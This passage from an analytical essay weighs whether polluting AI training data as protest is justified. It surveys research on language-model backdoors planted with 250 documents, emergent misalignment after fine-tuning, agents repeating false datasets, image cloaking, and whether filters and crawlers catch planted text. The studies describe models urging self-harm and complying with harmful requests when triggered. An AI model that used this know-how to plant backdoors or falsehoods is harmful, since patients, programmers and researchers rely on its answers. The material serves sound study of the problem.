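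That is a small share, but Graf and colleagues point out that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in the *Olmo 3* data. An attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to reach 0.13%, which nobody could do. A smaller campaign might still be enough for some purposes. Earlier researchers had planted a backdoor in a model with 250 documents, and Graf and colleagues calculate that getting that many through would take attempts on between 100,000 and a million pages, which they consider feasible for someone with automated posting software.

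They also trained small models on text that favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. When the planted text made up a thousandth of the training data, their largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a model trained on clean data. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers trained the models further to follow instructions, as developers do before release, and the gap for the largest model fell from 19 percentage points to less than three. That model had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the leading commercial models have.

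The inclusion estimate may be too high, because real sites can block automated posts in ways that an archived page doesn't reveal, and other developers filter differently. Even so, the study supports the objection. An artist working alone can cloak her own pictures, but someone who wants to change what models tell everyone this way has to post on a huge number of other people's pages, which governments and marketing firms can pay to do. Graf and colleagues also found that when a model rewrites web pages before training, a step some developers now use, the rewriting removes gibberish but keeps about two-thirds of planted claims meant to change beliefs. Rewriting therefore hinders a protester who only wants to break the model more than it hinders a propagandist.

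The targets with the fewest resources may also be the easiest to pollute. Graf and colleagues observe that planted text can more easily make up a large share of the existing text in a small language. Developers who publish their data sources and filters also give attackers more to study, though nobody has yet measured how much this helps them.

### Closing the open web

Critics also fear an arms race. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers could remove comments, or give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Site owners could require people to log in and limit how often they post. These defences are sensible, but they would shut out people who have good reasons to write anonymously, and models would learn less from ordinary conversation.

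Blocking known offenders isn't enough because they keep changing addresses, and NewsGuard calls the attempt to filter out the Pravda network "a whack-a-mole game". Reddit told AdNews that it now uses language models to detect coordinated fake behaviour and blocks 23 million views of spam a day. A volunteer who runs a gardening forum can't do anything similar, and may close it to outsiders. If enough sites do this, companies that can pay publishers for clean archives will have an advantage over universities and small firms that can't.

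This is a forecast, and nobody has shown that protest is causing it. Spam, propaganda and crawlers gave site owners plenty of reason to put up barriers before r/poisonai existed. Ford also expects AI companies to tolerate some poison on Reddit, because they can still use the rest to train models on grammar, vocabulary and jargon. The worry applies most to pollution on open forums and least to what people do on their own sites. Site owners who can make crawlers respect a refusal may even have less need to put their pages behind a login.

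### How defenders can reply

Defenders of pollution can say that allowing it for some people doesn't mean allowing it for everyone. Murderers plead self-defence too, but it remains legal, and courts judge each claim by who attacked whom and whether force was needed. A rule for pollution could likewise allow it only to a weaker party who acts openly and harms nobody except the company that wronged her, and the Pravda network would meet none of those conditions.

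This works if outsiders can check the conditions, as a court can examine a plea of self-defence. Outsiders can check them in case C, where a site owner serves junk only to crawlers that ignore her refusal. Anyone can read her robots.txt file and public notice, and can send a crawler that obeys the rules to see whether it receives junk. Her motives hardly matter, so the rule can safely apply to everybody. Even the Kremlin could use it only to serve junk on its own websites to crawlers it had told to stay away, which would be useless as propaganda.

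In case D, a campaigner posts false facts or faulty code in places that people read. The same rule counts against her, because she can't act openly or confine the harm to the company. Her only remaining justification is that she is the weaker party, which is easy to claim. A government that spreads propaganda can say that it is the underdog against Western media and American technology companies.

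Another reply is that powerful actors wouldn't stop even if every artist and campaigner did. The Russian Pravda network was at work well before Poison Fountain appeared. The reply is correct, but the rule against planting falsehoods also guides the people who decide what stays online. The company that blocked the Social Design Agency's sites could act without deciding whether the agency's cause was just. If planting falsehoods were acceptable in a good cause, hosts, moderators and Wikipedia's editors would have to judge the cause each time, usually without knowing who was behind the page. The campaigner's restraint won't end propaganda, but that doesn't make her own falsehoods any less harmful. The site owner in case C doesn't need this reply, because she puts nothing false in front of the public.

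Defenders can also question whether the collector deserves clean data. Brunton and Nissenbaum made this point about advertising databases, and it applies well to case C. A company that ignores a clear refusal has no good claim to an accurate copy of what it was told to leave alone. The site owner has to be careful, because her software might mistake a reader's browser or a library's archiving program for a hostile crawler. Obviously worthless junk would at least not deceive the reader or the library.

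In case D, this reply addresses the company but not the people who read the same page. Even if the company has no right to clean data, those readers have their own claim not to be misled, and they took nothing from the campaigner.

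## Who is harmed when training data is polluted

Whether polluted training data harms bystanders is partly an empirical question. If it harms only the company that took the data, an artist or campaigner has to justify the harm only to that company. If it also harms patients or programmers, she has to meet the stricter limit of wide proportionality, which covers harm to people who aren't liable to be harmed. Several experiments bear on this, although most of the researchers had hostile attackers in mind rather than protesters.

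### People who rely on a model's answers

In January 2025 Alber and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature Medicine* in which they put false medical articles into The Pile, a popular public collection of training text. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that, for vaccines, the team replaced one million of 100 billion tokens, the fragments of text from which a model learns, with about 2,000 false articles. Changing this 0.001% of the training data led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content.

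*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses of language models, reports that the model's scores on standard language tests didn't change. NYU Langone, the New York medical centre where the team works, also reports that the most popular open benchmarks couldn't detect the poisoned models. A developer who relied on those tests would have had no reason to hold the model back, and a hospital no reason to reject it. Until somebody discovers this kind of pollution, it does the company very little harm but puts patients at risk.

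The result is easy to overstate. The team put its articles straight into the collection, so they didn't have to get past a crawler or a curation pipeline. The review describes the test prompts as adversarial, which usually means that researchers wrote them to provoke bad answers, so the increase might be smaller for ordinary questions. And 0.001% of a modern training set is a lot of text. For the 5.9 trillion tokens behind *Olmo 3*, it would be 59 million, or roughly 118,000 articles of the same length, all of which would have to survive the filters. (This assumes that the share of bad text matters more than the number of articles, which may not be true.)

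Even a small increase in false answers could matter if millions of people ask a model about their health, partly because those answers can be persuasive. *Generative AI and health misinformation* reviews studies in which language models often added causes, reasons and scientific-sounding language to false claims. These additions make misinformation more plausible and easier to remember. Someone who reads a false claim on a forum may also see other people object to it, but a chatbot user may see only the model's polished version.

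Alber's team also built a partial remedy that checks a model's answers against a large map of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of harmful answers, and 81.3% of its warnings were correct. NYU Langone says it runs on consumer-grade hardware. Patients would face less risk if companies used such checks, but the method needs an agreed body of facts, which many subjects don't have.

### Programmers and faulty code

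A programmer who asks a model for code usually means to run it, so a security hole in that code can put both the programmer and the software's users at risk. Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training, called fine-tuning, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions answers that called for the eradication of humanity and others that told users to electrocute themselves. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general bad behaviour "emergent misalignment".

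*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises two controls that Betley's team ran. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as teaching material. So the flaws alone weren't enough, and it seems to have mattered that the assistant was giving insecure code to someone who hadn't asked for it.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect with bad advice on eight subjects other than code, including health, law and personal finance. One model fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

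If planted web pages worked like this, a campaigner who posted faulty code to annoy AI companies might also make their chatbots dangerous to teenagers and people in distress. She couldn't choose which conversations went wrong, and it would be hard to predict how bad the damage would be. Domingues and colleagues point out that many studies of emergent misalignment use fewer than about fifty test questions, that the results change with which model grades the answers, and that graders can confuse malice with a general loss of ability. They put 3,202 questions to eight open-weight models (models that anyone can download), each fine-tuned on 13 different datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour could behave badly in quite different ways. This matters for bystanders because a model that flatters its users harms different people from one that gives out dangerous instructions.

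### Why web pages may do less damage than fine-tuning

Results from fine-tuning may not carry over to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from billions of web pages. In fine-tuning, a developer can train a finished model on only bad examples, all written as conversations between a user and an assistant. In pretraining, a campaigner's pages would be scattered among trillions of tokens of other text, and the developer would then train the model further to be helpful and safe.

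Wang and colleagues found that the effect depended on how much of the fine-tuning data was wrong. With human-written text, they got broad misbehaviour only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the parts of a model linked to misbehaviour. The results contained a lot of villains, domination and mockery. The researchers cleaned up a selection and fine-tuned three open-weight models on it. At worst, a model gave misaligned answers 4.58% of the time, and 32.08% of that model's answers were incoherent. When they instead fine-tuned on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same documents, the misaligned share reached 10.42%,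 with fewer than a tenth of answers incoherent.

They couldn't tell whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-generated phrasing made the difference. If the format matters most, ordinary web pages are a poor way to cause emergent misalignment. If the phrasing matters most, the result is less reassuring about Poison Fountain, whose text comes from a generator.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For one model, about 1% of the training data consisted of extra documents about AI systems behaving badly. The researchers then asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of invented situations. In situations that matched the added documents, the share of bad choices rose from 45% to 51%. In other situations, it was 40% with or without the extra documents.

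After the usual safety training, the model trained on the extra documents chose the bad action less often than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues report that some other ways of adding such text had a lasting effect, so later training doesn't always repair the damage. But the change was fairly small, even though their share of bad text was a thousand times larger than in the medical experiment. Their documents also described misbehaving AI systems, so the experiment provides little evidence about flaws in code.

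*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) gives another reason for doubt. In its experiments, adding toxic text to pretraining data made models more toxic, as expected, but models trained on 10% toxic text were easier to detoxify afterwards than models trained on none. This may well hold for insults, which a developer can recognise and train against. But a developer who doesn't know about a false drug dose or a subtle security hole has no reason to train against it.

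None of this protects programmers who copy faulty code straight from a public library without using AI.

### Small developers and open models

The same amount of bad text makes up a larger share of a smaller training set. In its research on poisoning, Anthropic trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, so the training sets ranged from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens. A million false tokens would make up about 0.008% of the smallest set and 0.0004% of the largest. If the harm depends on that share, a small developer's exposure is more than twenty times as high as a large one's, but if it depends on the number of false documents, the small model's size doesn't make it more vulnerable.

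Small developers can reuse published filters, such as those for *Olmo 3*, or start from a collection somebody else has already cleaned. But cleaning for a new kind of pollution can be wasteful. When Tice and colleagues wanted a training set without discussion of AI, their blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, and they filled the gap by repeating other documents.

Starting again costs even more. Each of their training runs took about 20,000 hours of processing on H100s, powerful chips made for AI. A large company can afford that, but a university group that discovers a fault after training may have spent its whole budget. Some repairs are cheaper. Tice and colleagues added good examples only in the last tenth of training and still got most of the benefit. But they were encouraging good behaviour, which may be easier than finding and correcting a false fact.

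Mistakes in open models are also harder to undo. A company that runs its own chatbot can replace a faulty model for all its users at once. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but people who downloaded the old one may keep using it or build other models on it.

### Scientists and their research agents

Scientists increasingly use AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, to find and analyse data. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested whether false datasets could mislead these agents when the scientist using them is honest. They chose five subjects: immigration and birth rates in Europe, discrimination in hiring, traffic stops of Black drivers in Philadelphia, the safety of driverless cars, and the effect of generative AI on people's motivation. For each, they took a genuine dataset and made two false versions,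 one that contradicted the original finding and one that exaggerated it.

They gave research questions on these subjects to three widely used agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The questions came in three wordings, from a single neutral sentence to a detailed request for critical analysis, and none mentioned a particular dataset. They ran each combination five times, for a total of 450 runs.

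The agents downloaded the false dataset in 84% of the runs. In 49.6% they repeated its false finding in their final report without any caveat, and in another 9.8% they used it but raised doubts. They flagged a problem with the data in only 6% of runs, and usually attributed it to honest error. Gemini CLI repeated the false finding without a caveat in 62% of its runs, compared with 55% for Claude Code and 31% for Codex.

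The detailed critical request cut the share of reports with a false conclusion from 61% to 27%. Agents given this request were less likely to download the false data, or they set it aside because it didn't suit their chosen method, but they weren't much better at recognising that it was false. Sometimes an agent had both versions of the data and questioned the genuine one. In one run, an agent said the false dataset came from a pre-registered study, meaning one whose plan the researchers had published in advance, although nothing in the dataset indicated this.

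Neither the scientist in this situation nor the people her research describes have taken anything from anybody. If a city relied on a false finding that police were stopping fewer Black drivers, those drivers would be harmed, whatever the dataset's creator thought of AI companies. Gyevnár and colleagues expect the harm to be especially serious if false data misleads policymakers.

Some features of the experiment may have made the agents look more gullible than they are. Experts disagree on all five subjects, and an agent might be harder to fool in physics or medicine. The researchers also built the search tool and told the agents to look for data with it, although they found that agents searched for datasets without that instruction too. The experiment didn't test training. The agents picked up the false data while working, much as DuckDuckGo's search tool picked up the story about Trump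 and rabies, though the researchers note that AI companies might also collect such datasets for training.

Scientists can protect themselves by making agents check the data they use. When agents were told only to behave like careful scientists, 16.7% of runs still ended with a false finding that went unquestioned. That figure fell to zero when the researchers also made the agents check each dataset's origins, statistics and agreement with related data. However, the stricter check led agents to advise against genuine datasets in three cases, and it takes time that scientists could have spent on their own questions.

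The researchers took great care not to cause the harm they were studying. They kept the false datasets in private storage and altered the hosting sites' replies so that the agents would think the datasets were public. They have locked the data behind a password and say that nobody should carry out such an attack under any circumstances. Unlike a campaigner, they had no grievance and could learn what they wanted without publishing anything. But their precautions protected other scientists and the public, who are just as exposed when the person posting false data has a grievance.

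### People who clean and label data

Ali Alkhatib, the researcher who liked the idea of using polluted data to make demands, asked in MIT Technology Review whether poisoning might simply make more work for content moderators and the people who clean and label companies' training data. Supporters of the tactic rarely mention these workers. Alkhatib gave no figures.

Who is harmed probably depends on the kind of pollution. Simple software can filter out most of a tarpit's junk, which uses some of the company's computing power but makes little work for its workers. But someone who knows the subject may have to read a believable false statement about a medicine. Automated checking doesn't remove that work entirely. Gyevnár and colleagues had a language model grade their 450 runs, and one of them still graded 45 by hand to check its grading.

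The harm also depends on how people are paid. Workers on an hourly wage might get more hours from the extra work, while those paid per item would do harder work for the same money, and volunteer forum moderators would get nothing. Defenders of pollution can fairly reply that strikes also make extra work for other employees, and few people think this makes strikes wrong. But colleagues can often see why a strike is happening and decide whether to support it, while a labeller sorting true from false statements about drugs may not know there is a protest.

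### A music campaign that did little harm

In all these experiments somebody adds false or harmful material, but people can also change what a system learns without saying anything false. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) studies how fans might promote a little-known musician on a streaming service. Each fan adds the same new song to one of her playlists, at a place the group has agreed on, and leaves the rest of the playlist unchanged. The service then trains on these playlists along with everyone else's.

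They simulated this with a recommendation model that the streaming service Deezer had used for all its customers and a million playlists made by Spotify users. Tiny groups, some with as few as 60 playlists, could get the song recommended up to 25 times as often as one would expect from its share of the playlists. In Baumann and Mendler-Dünner's example, if 10,000 plays earn a musician $40, 25 times as many would earn $1,000.

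The campaign did little harm to other listeners. The quality of recommendations fell only slightly, and fans who took part got recommendations as good as before. Even when the group controlled more than 3% of the playlists, fewer than 15% of the recommendations of its song displaced one the listener would have wanted. In a simulated comparison, a cruder campaign won just as many recommendations but always displaced a relevant song, and the service got considerably worse.

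Other musicians lost something, because each recommendation for this song replaced one for another. The losses were spread over artists of all levels of popularity, and no single artist lost much. This seems acceptable if the campaign helps somebody whom the service would otherwise have ignored, since in the study 80% of recommendations went to only 10% of artists. In his thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) presents the method as a way to make recommendations more equitable for emerging artists. The 2024 paper concedes that famous artists, or somebody who controls many playlists, could also use it, which would make recommendations less fair. The simulation also included only one group, and listeners might notice the difference if hundreds of groups did this at once.

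### What keeps the harm small

Steering a system can do harm even when the system still seems to work well. The fans' steering left the service nearly as good as before, and it did little harm because there is no correct answer to which song should come next. The false vaccine articles and false datasets also left models fluent and apparently competent, but they steered them towards particular answers to the kinds of questions patients and scientists ask. Those questions have correct answers, or at least better and worse ones, and the people asking may act on what they are told.

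The fans could also be fairly sure that they affected only one song. An artist can be similarly confident if she cloaks her pictures with a tool that affects only imitations of her style, though Nightshade's effects may spill over to related prompts. Somebody who plants false facts or faulty code can't be as confident, because the fine-tuning experiments show that a narrow fault can spread to unrelated subjects, although web pages seem much less likely to cause this.

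Damage that a developer can see tends to harm only the developer. In experiments by Vetter and colleagues, fine-tuning on web documents made one model incoherent in up to 83% of its answers, and no company would release such a model.

Other damage is much harder to see. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on 6,000 recipes, 10% to 30% of which were harmful fish recipes and the rest harmless. The models never gave a misaligned answer to general questions, so a developer who tested them only on those would have released them. But they sometimes gave misaligned answers when the questions contained cues related to the harmful recipes.

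It also matters whose data someone changes. The woman in case A, who sends decoy searches, falsifies a record of herself, and the fans rearranged their own playlists. Other people had no particular right to expect either to be accurate. But people use a public dataset or code library on the understanding that contributors are trying to get it right. Even withholding one's own data can affect others. MIT Technology Review describes a simulation in which 30% of a film service's users withheld their data and the accuracy of its recommendations fell by half. Other viewers may have lost more from this than listeners did from the music campaign, but viewers aren't entitled to one another's data.

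Some pollution is easy to undo. The fans can take the song out of their playlists before the service next trains its model, and an artist can post clean copies of her pictures. Models can also recover. Wang and colleagues removed the misbehaviour that insecure code had caused by fine-tuning on about 200 good examples. But they knew what was wrong with the model, and a developer who doesn't know won't know to fix it. Correcting a model also doesn't help somebody who has already taken the wrong dose.

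By these standards, the collector bears most of the harm in cases B and C. The artist in case B uses a tool like Glaze, and the site owner in case C serves junk only to crawlers that ignore her refusal. The campaigner in case D, who posts falsehoods on pages that people read and models train on, does badly by nearly every standard.

### Can anyone trace an injury to a protest?

None of these studies traces an injury to protest pollution. Their experiments and simulations can show that harm is possible, but not that a protester has caused it. The rabies story did reach the public, but a false news story is very different from a physical injury.

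Tracing a patient's harm to polluted training data would be very difficult. She would have to remember what the chatbot had told her, and a doctor would have to connect that answer with her illness. Someone would then have to show that the model had learned the error from a campaigner's page, rather than picking it up from an honest mistake elsewhere or making it up. Most companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't look for the page there. In their laboratory study, Vetter and colleagues had to search a public collection as a stand-in, because nobody outside the companies knew what data the four models had been trained on.

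A lack of traced injuries is therefore weak evidence that pollution is safe. It is some evidence against frequent and obvious harm, since people would probably notice if a popular chatbot started giving thousands of patients the same dangerous advice. It is much weaker evidence against rare errors, or errors that look like the ordinary mistakes chatbots make.

Pollution may also injure few people because it doesn't work. If filters remove a campaigner's pages before training, the pages can't hurt anyone through a model or weaken it. So she can't defend them as harmless for that reason and also claim that they slow AI down. An artist who cloaks her pictures doesn't have this problem, because she only needs a model to fail to copy her style, which doesn't require anyone else to get a worse answer.

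## Whether pollution changes models or companies' conduct

Whether polluting training data is permissible depends partly on whether it works, because even a small harm is disproportionate if the pollution has no prospect of doing good. The chance of success needn't always be high, but someone who puts patients at risk needs good evidence that the pollution will achieve something.

Protest can also have value as expression. People march against wars they don't expect to stop, because they want the government and their neighbours to know that they object. When people rushed to download Nightshade, AI companies could see how strongly many artists felt, whether or not the tool affected their models. But people can't recognise a poisoned page as a protest if it passes for ordinary text. A campaigner could also make her point just as well in an open letter.

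### Cloaked pictures

Most image generators convert a picture into a much shorter list of numbers that records its main visual features. Two pictures that look almost identical to a person can produce quite different lists. Glaze, a tool developed by a team at the University of Chicago, makes small changes to an artwork that move its list towards that of a work in another style. If someone trains a generator on an artist's altered charcoal portraits to imitate her, the results may look more like abstract paintings.

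In their 2023 paper on Glaze, Shan and colleagues surveyed more than 1,000 artists and scored the imitations by computer. Glaze disrupted mimicry more than 92% of the time under ordinary conditions and more than 85% against the countermeasures the researchers tried.

Nightshade, from the same team, attacks the connection between words and pictures. It might alter a picture of a dog so that a model detects the features of a cat. A generator that trains on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when a user asks for dogs. Shan and colleagues reported in *Nightshade* (2024) that fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt a prompt, because even a huge collection contains fairly few pictures of any one thing. Researchers had expected such an attack to need millions, since generators train on billions of pictures.

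The damage also spread to related concepts, so an attack on "dog" affected "puppy", "husky" and "wolf". When the team attacked enough different prompts at once, the generator could no longer produce sensible pictures of most things.

Nightshade's makers say they want to make training on unlicensed pictures so expensive that developers would rather pay for a licence, not to break models. They offer the tool as a last defence against scrapers that ignore requests not to scrape. Their plan depends on how much it costs developers to deal with altered pictures. If a licence costs a dollar per picture and a reliable check for Nightshade costs a hundredth of a cent, the tool adds only the price of the check to the cost of scraping, and the developer still has no financial reason to buy the licence.

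Later research suggests that getting past these protections does indeed take little effort. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested Glaze and similar tools and asked people to judge the imitations. They found that an imitator could easily get past every tool, and warned that the tools give artists a false sense of security. Tramèr, a co-author, later gave the NeurIPS talk on why collective defences against AI disappoint. In *LightShed*, Foerster and colleagues (2025) detected Nightshade's alterations with 99.98% accuracy and could largely undo them. In *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied textual inversion, a common way of teaching an existing generator a new subject from a few pictures. They report that their defence against six kinds of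 image poisoning brought results back to the level of training on clean pictures.

Cloaking has a built-in disadvantage because an artist has to choose her protection when she posts a picture and can't improve copies that other people have already made, while an imitator can keep the picture and wait for a better technique. Zhang and colleagues note in their review of this research that such protections weaken once model trainers adapt to them.

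A cloak may still deter a casual imitator who doesn't know the techniques for getting around it or won't bother to use them. Detection can also help the artist. A developer who detects Nightshade and leaves the picture out has done what many artists wanted, and one who cleans the picture and trains on it anyway can hardly claim not to have known that the artist objected. Because a tool like Glaze does so little harm to anyone else, an artist can justify using it even if it isn't very likely to work. A weak cloak mainly puts the artist herself at risk, if she trusts it and posts work she would otherwise have kept offline.

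### What 250 documents can do

The most widely quoted result for text comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. To find out how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor, they trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. These documents taught a model to produce gibberish whenever a particular trigger phrase appeared.

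The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models make up for the extra clean text by learning more from each example.

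In the experiment, the models kept writing normally unless the trigger appeared, and the researchers counted the attack as a success partly for that reason. The result doesn't support the common belief that 250 bad documents can ruin any model. A protester who posted 250 such documents to make a chatbot worse would have failed even if all of them had reached the training data, because anyone who never typed the trigger would have noticed nothing wrong.

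The result should be more worrying to people who fear sabotage than encouraging to protesters. A model that produces gibberish after a rare phrase is a nuisance at most, but the team also planted a more dangerous backdoor while fine-tuning a finished model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model then complied with harmful requests that included the trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Anyone who knows such a trigger has hidden power over other people's software, and it would be odd for a movement against unaccountable power to want that.

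The attack is harder in practice. The researchers put their documents straight into the training data, whereas Graf and colleagues thought an outsider would need a huge number of attempts. Backdoors can also fade. One that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened when Souly's team kept training the model on clean text, though how fast depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

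### Making a whole model worse

Someone who wants a model to get worse for everybody needs far more text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of damage in models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters. They added different amounts of gibberish, or of answers in French, to English training text. Then they compared each model with a matching one that had seen only the clean text, and tested how well both predicted ordinary writing. The damage roughly followed a power law:

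damage ≈ C × (poisoned share)^a

Damage here means the relative rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, so 0.05 means a 5% rise. C sets how sensitive the model is overall. The exponent a determines how quickly the damage shrinks as the poisoned share shrinks. If a is 1, a tenth of the poison does a tenth of the damage. If a is 2, it does a hundredth, and if a is 0.5, about a third.

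There is a simple argument that a should be 2. Training on clean text brings a model close to a point where its error is lowest. A little poison moves the model away from that point by a distance proportional to the poisoned share, and near a smooth minimum the error rises with the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues prove that the argument holds whenever the error changes smoothly enough with the share of poison. But the exponents they measured weren't whole numbers, so the argument can't fully explain their results.

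Their explanation is that a lot of what a model learns comes from rare examples. They show this in a simplified learner that they can analyse exactly, which has to limit how much influence any extreme example has. A strict limit throws away useful rare examples, while a loose one lets the poison in, and the best compromise produces a fractional exponent. The exponent also depends on how much clean data the learner has. In one version, it is 1 when clean data is plentiful. When clean data is scarce, it is 0.5, because a single poisoned example can outweigh the few clean ones on the same point. If real models behave like this, subjects and languages with little text would be the most vulnerable to poisoning.

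The researchers call the link to real language models an open question, and the models they trained are tiny beside commercial ones. In their experiments, both C and a were higher for larger models at the end of the planned training. A higher exponent means that the damage falls faster as the poisoned share shrinks, which would make it harder to harm a large model with a small amount of junk.

These findings are compatible with the result about 250 documents. Almost no other training data contains the trigger phrase, so there is little to counteract what the model learns about it from the poisoned documents. But a model's general ability depends on all its training data, and the clean text dilutes the effect of the poisoned documents.

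### What reaches the training data

People who use these tools disagree about whether the output gets past AI developers' filters. Zhang and colleagues, at the CISPA research centre in Germany, examined 931,640 Reddit posts from November 2022 to June 2026. Of the 43 discussions with testable claims about text and code tools, 11 included claims that the output gets past the filters and 16 included predictions that the filters would catch it. In anti-AI communities, nearly half of the discussions announcing a new tool also contained sceptical remarks. Poison Fountain's community is more confident. About 40% of its 306 discussions include a claim that the poison works and only 16% include any doubt, but Poison Fountain's developer wrote more than half of the posts.

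The researchers then checked the claims by collecting 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026. Three researchers read a sample of 322 and found at least one defect in 219 (68%). The most common defect was broken logic. Other responses misused real programming functions or made things up, such as a baseball game played by the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that doesn't exist. The researchers found nothing wrong with about a third of the sample, and training on those responses would presumably not harm a model.

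Next they ran the output through filters that developers have published. The code filter, from the StarCoder2 project, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The code that got through was defective almost as often as the code that went in. The three pipelines for prose kept between 0.1% and 50.8% of it, but none rejected a text because it was false.

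This supports the campaigners' claim that filters don't catch errors. But a page has to be crawled before it reaches a filter, and the crawling results are much worse for the campaigners. In six monthly Common Crawl archives, from January to June 2026, the researchers found only 14 documents from Poison Fountain's feed, ten containing code and four containing prose. The real total may well be higher, because those 14 come from the developer's own address, while other site owners pass the poison on under theirs. The AI companies' own crawlers may also have collected more, and the companies don't publish what they fetch. Still, the one independently run copy that the researchers looked up didn't appear in the archive.

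The code in StarCoder2's training data comes from public repositories, not web pages, so the 93.6% figure for code applies only to code that somebody uploads to such a repository. The researchers didn't train a model on any of this material, so they can't tell how much damage it would do.

Tarpits left more traces in the same archives, which held 495 different pages from a Nepenthes maze and 55 from a maze a blogger had built. Zhang and colleagues also searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a public training set, and found one Nepenthes page.

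A tarpit can succeed even if few of its pages survive, though, since its main purpose is to waste a crawler's time. To test that, the researchers sent a crawler into a private copy of Iocaine's maze and into an ordinary site with similar pages. It finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. In the maze, each request led to more than four new addresses on average, and when the crawler reached the researchers' limit of 1,500 requests, it still had 5,053 addresses left to visit. A crawler with a sensible limit per site will escape, so the site owner in case C, who serves junk only to crawlers that ignore her refusal, can waste some of a company's effort but can't count on driving it away.

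Suppose a thousand site owners ran a campaign far bigger than any of these, each serving 10,000 junk pages of 1,000 tokens, for a total of 10 billion tokens. If a developer collected and kept every page, the junk would make up about 0.07% of a training set of 15 trillion tokens. That is nearly 24,000 times as much text as Souly's team needed for a backdoor. But it would do only a fifteenth of the damage of a 1% share if damage is proportional to the junk's share, and less than a two-hundredth if damage is proportional to the square of that share. Filters would reduce the share further. Even if crawlers fetched all ten million pages, the junk would make up 0.034% of the training set with the most lenient pipeline and 0.00007% with the strictest, at the rates that Zhang and colleagues measured for Poison Fountain's prose.

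A campaigner who wants to make models worse overall therefore has little reason to expect success. She would have a better chance with a backdoor, or with a false claim about an obscure subject, where little clean text contradicts her. But these kinds of pollution are the most likely to reach users unnoticed, so choosing them weakens her case in every respect except its chance of success.

### How large a group has to be

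A group may get further by teaching a system one particular thing. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out how many people that takes. Imagine freelancers whose CVs go through a program that sorts them into types of job. Members of a group all add the same inconspicuous mark to their CVs and label them with the job they want. They hope that the program will learn to connect the mark with that job. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, restate the guarantee as follows:

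S(α) ≥ 1 − [(1 − α)/α] × ξ × [(1 − ε)Δ + ε]/(1 − 2ε)

S is the group's success, the proportion of CVs with the mark that the program assigns to the chosen job. α is the group's share of the training data, and ξ is how often the mark already appears in everyone else's CVs. Δ, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how strongly those other CVs link the mark to a different job. ε measures how far the program falls short of the best one trainable on the same data.

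Suppose a group supplies 1% of the CVs and its mark appears in one in a thousand of the others. If Δ is 0.5 and the program is as good as it can be, so that ε is 0, the group's success is at least 1 − 99 × 0.001 × 0.5, or about 95%. An ε of 0.05 lowers that minimum to about 94%. The group's size matters more, since the minimum falls to 50% with 0.1% of the CVs and to almost zero with 0.05%. A smaller group might still succeed, because the formula gives only a minimum, but its members couldn't count on it.

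The rarity of the mark matters just as much. If it already appeared in a tenth of all other CVs, the group would have to supply half of the training data to get the same 95% guarantee. So a small group can control how a program treats CVs with an unusual mark, but it can't easily change how the program treats ordinary CVs. The experiments on language models had similar results.

The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' project page on Hardt and colleagues' work, *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, reports that experiments on freelancers' CVs confirmed the theory and that success grows rapidly with the share of workers who take part. Success also depends on members following instructions. Karan and colleagues repeated the CV experiment with some members getting the mark on their CV or its label wrong. In a group that supplied 0.5% of the data, enough mistakes cut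 the success rate from nearly 100% to below 60%. A group half that size in which 10% of members made mistakes did better than the larger group when 40% of its members made them. Groups whose members could change their CVs but not the labels needed to be much bigger.

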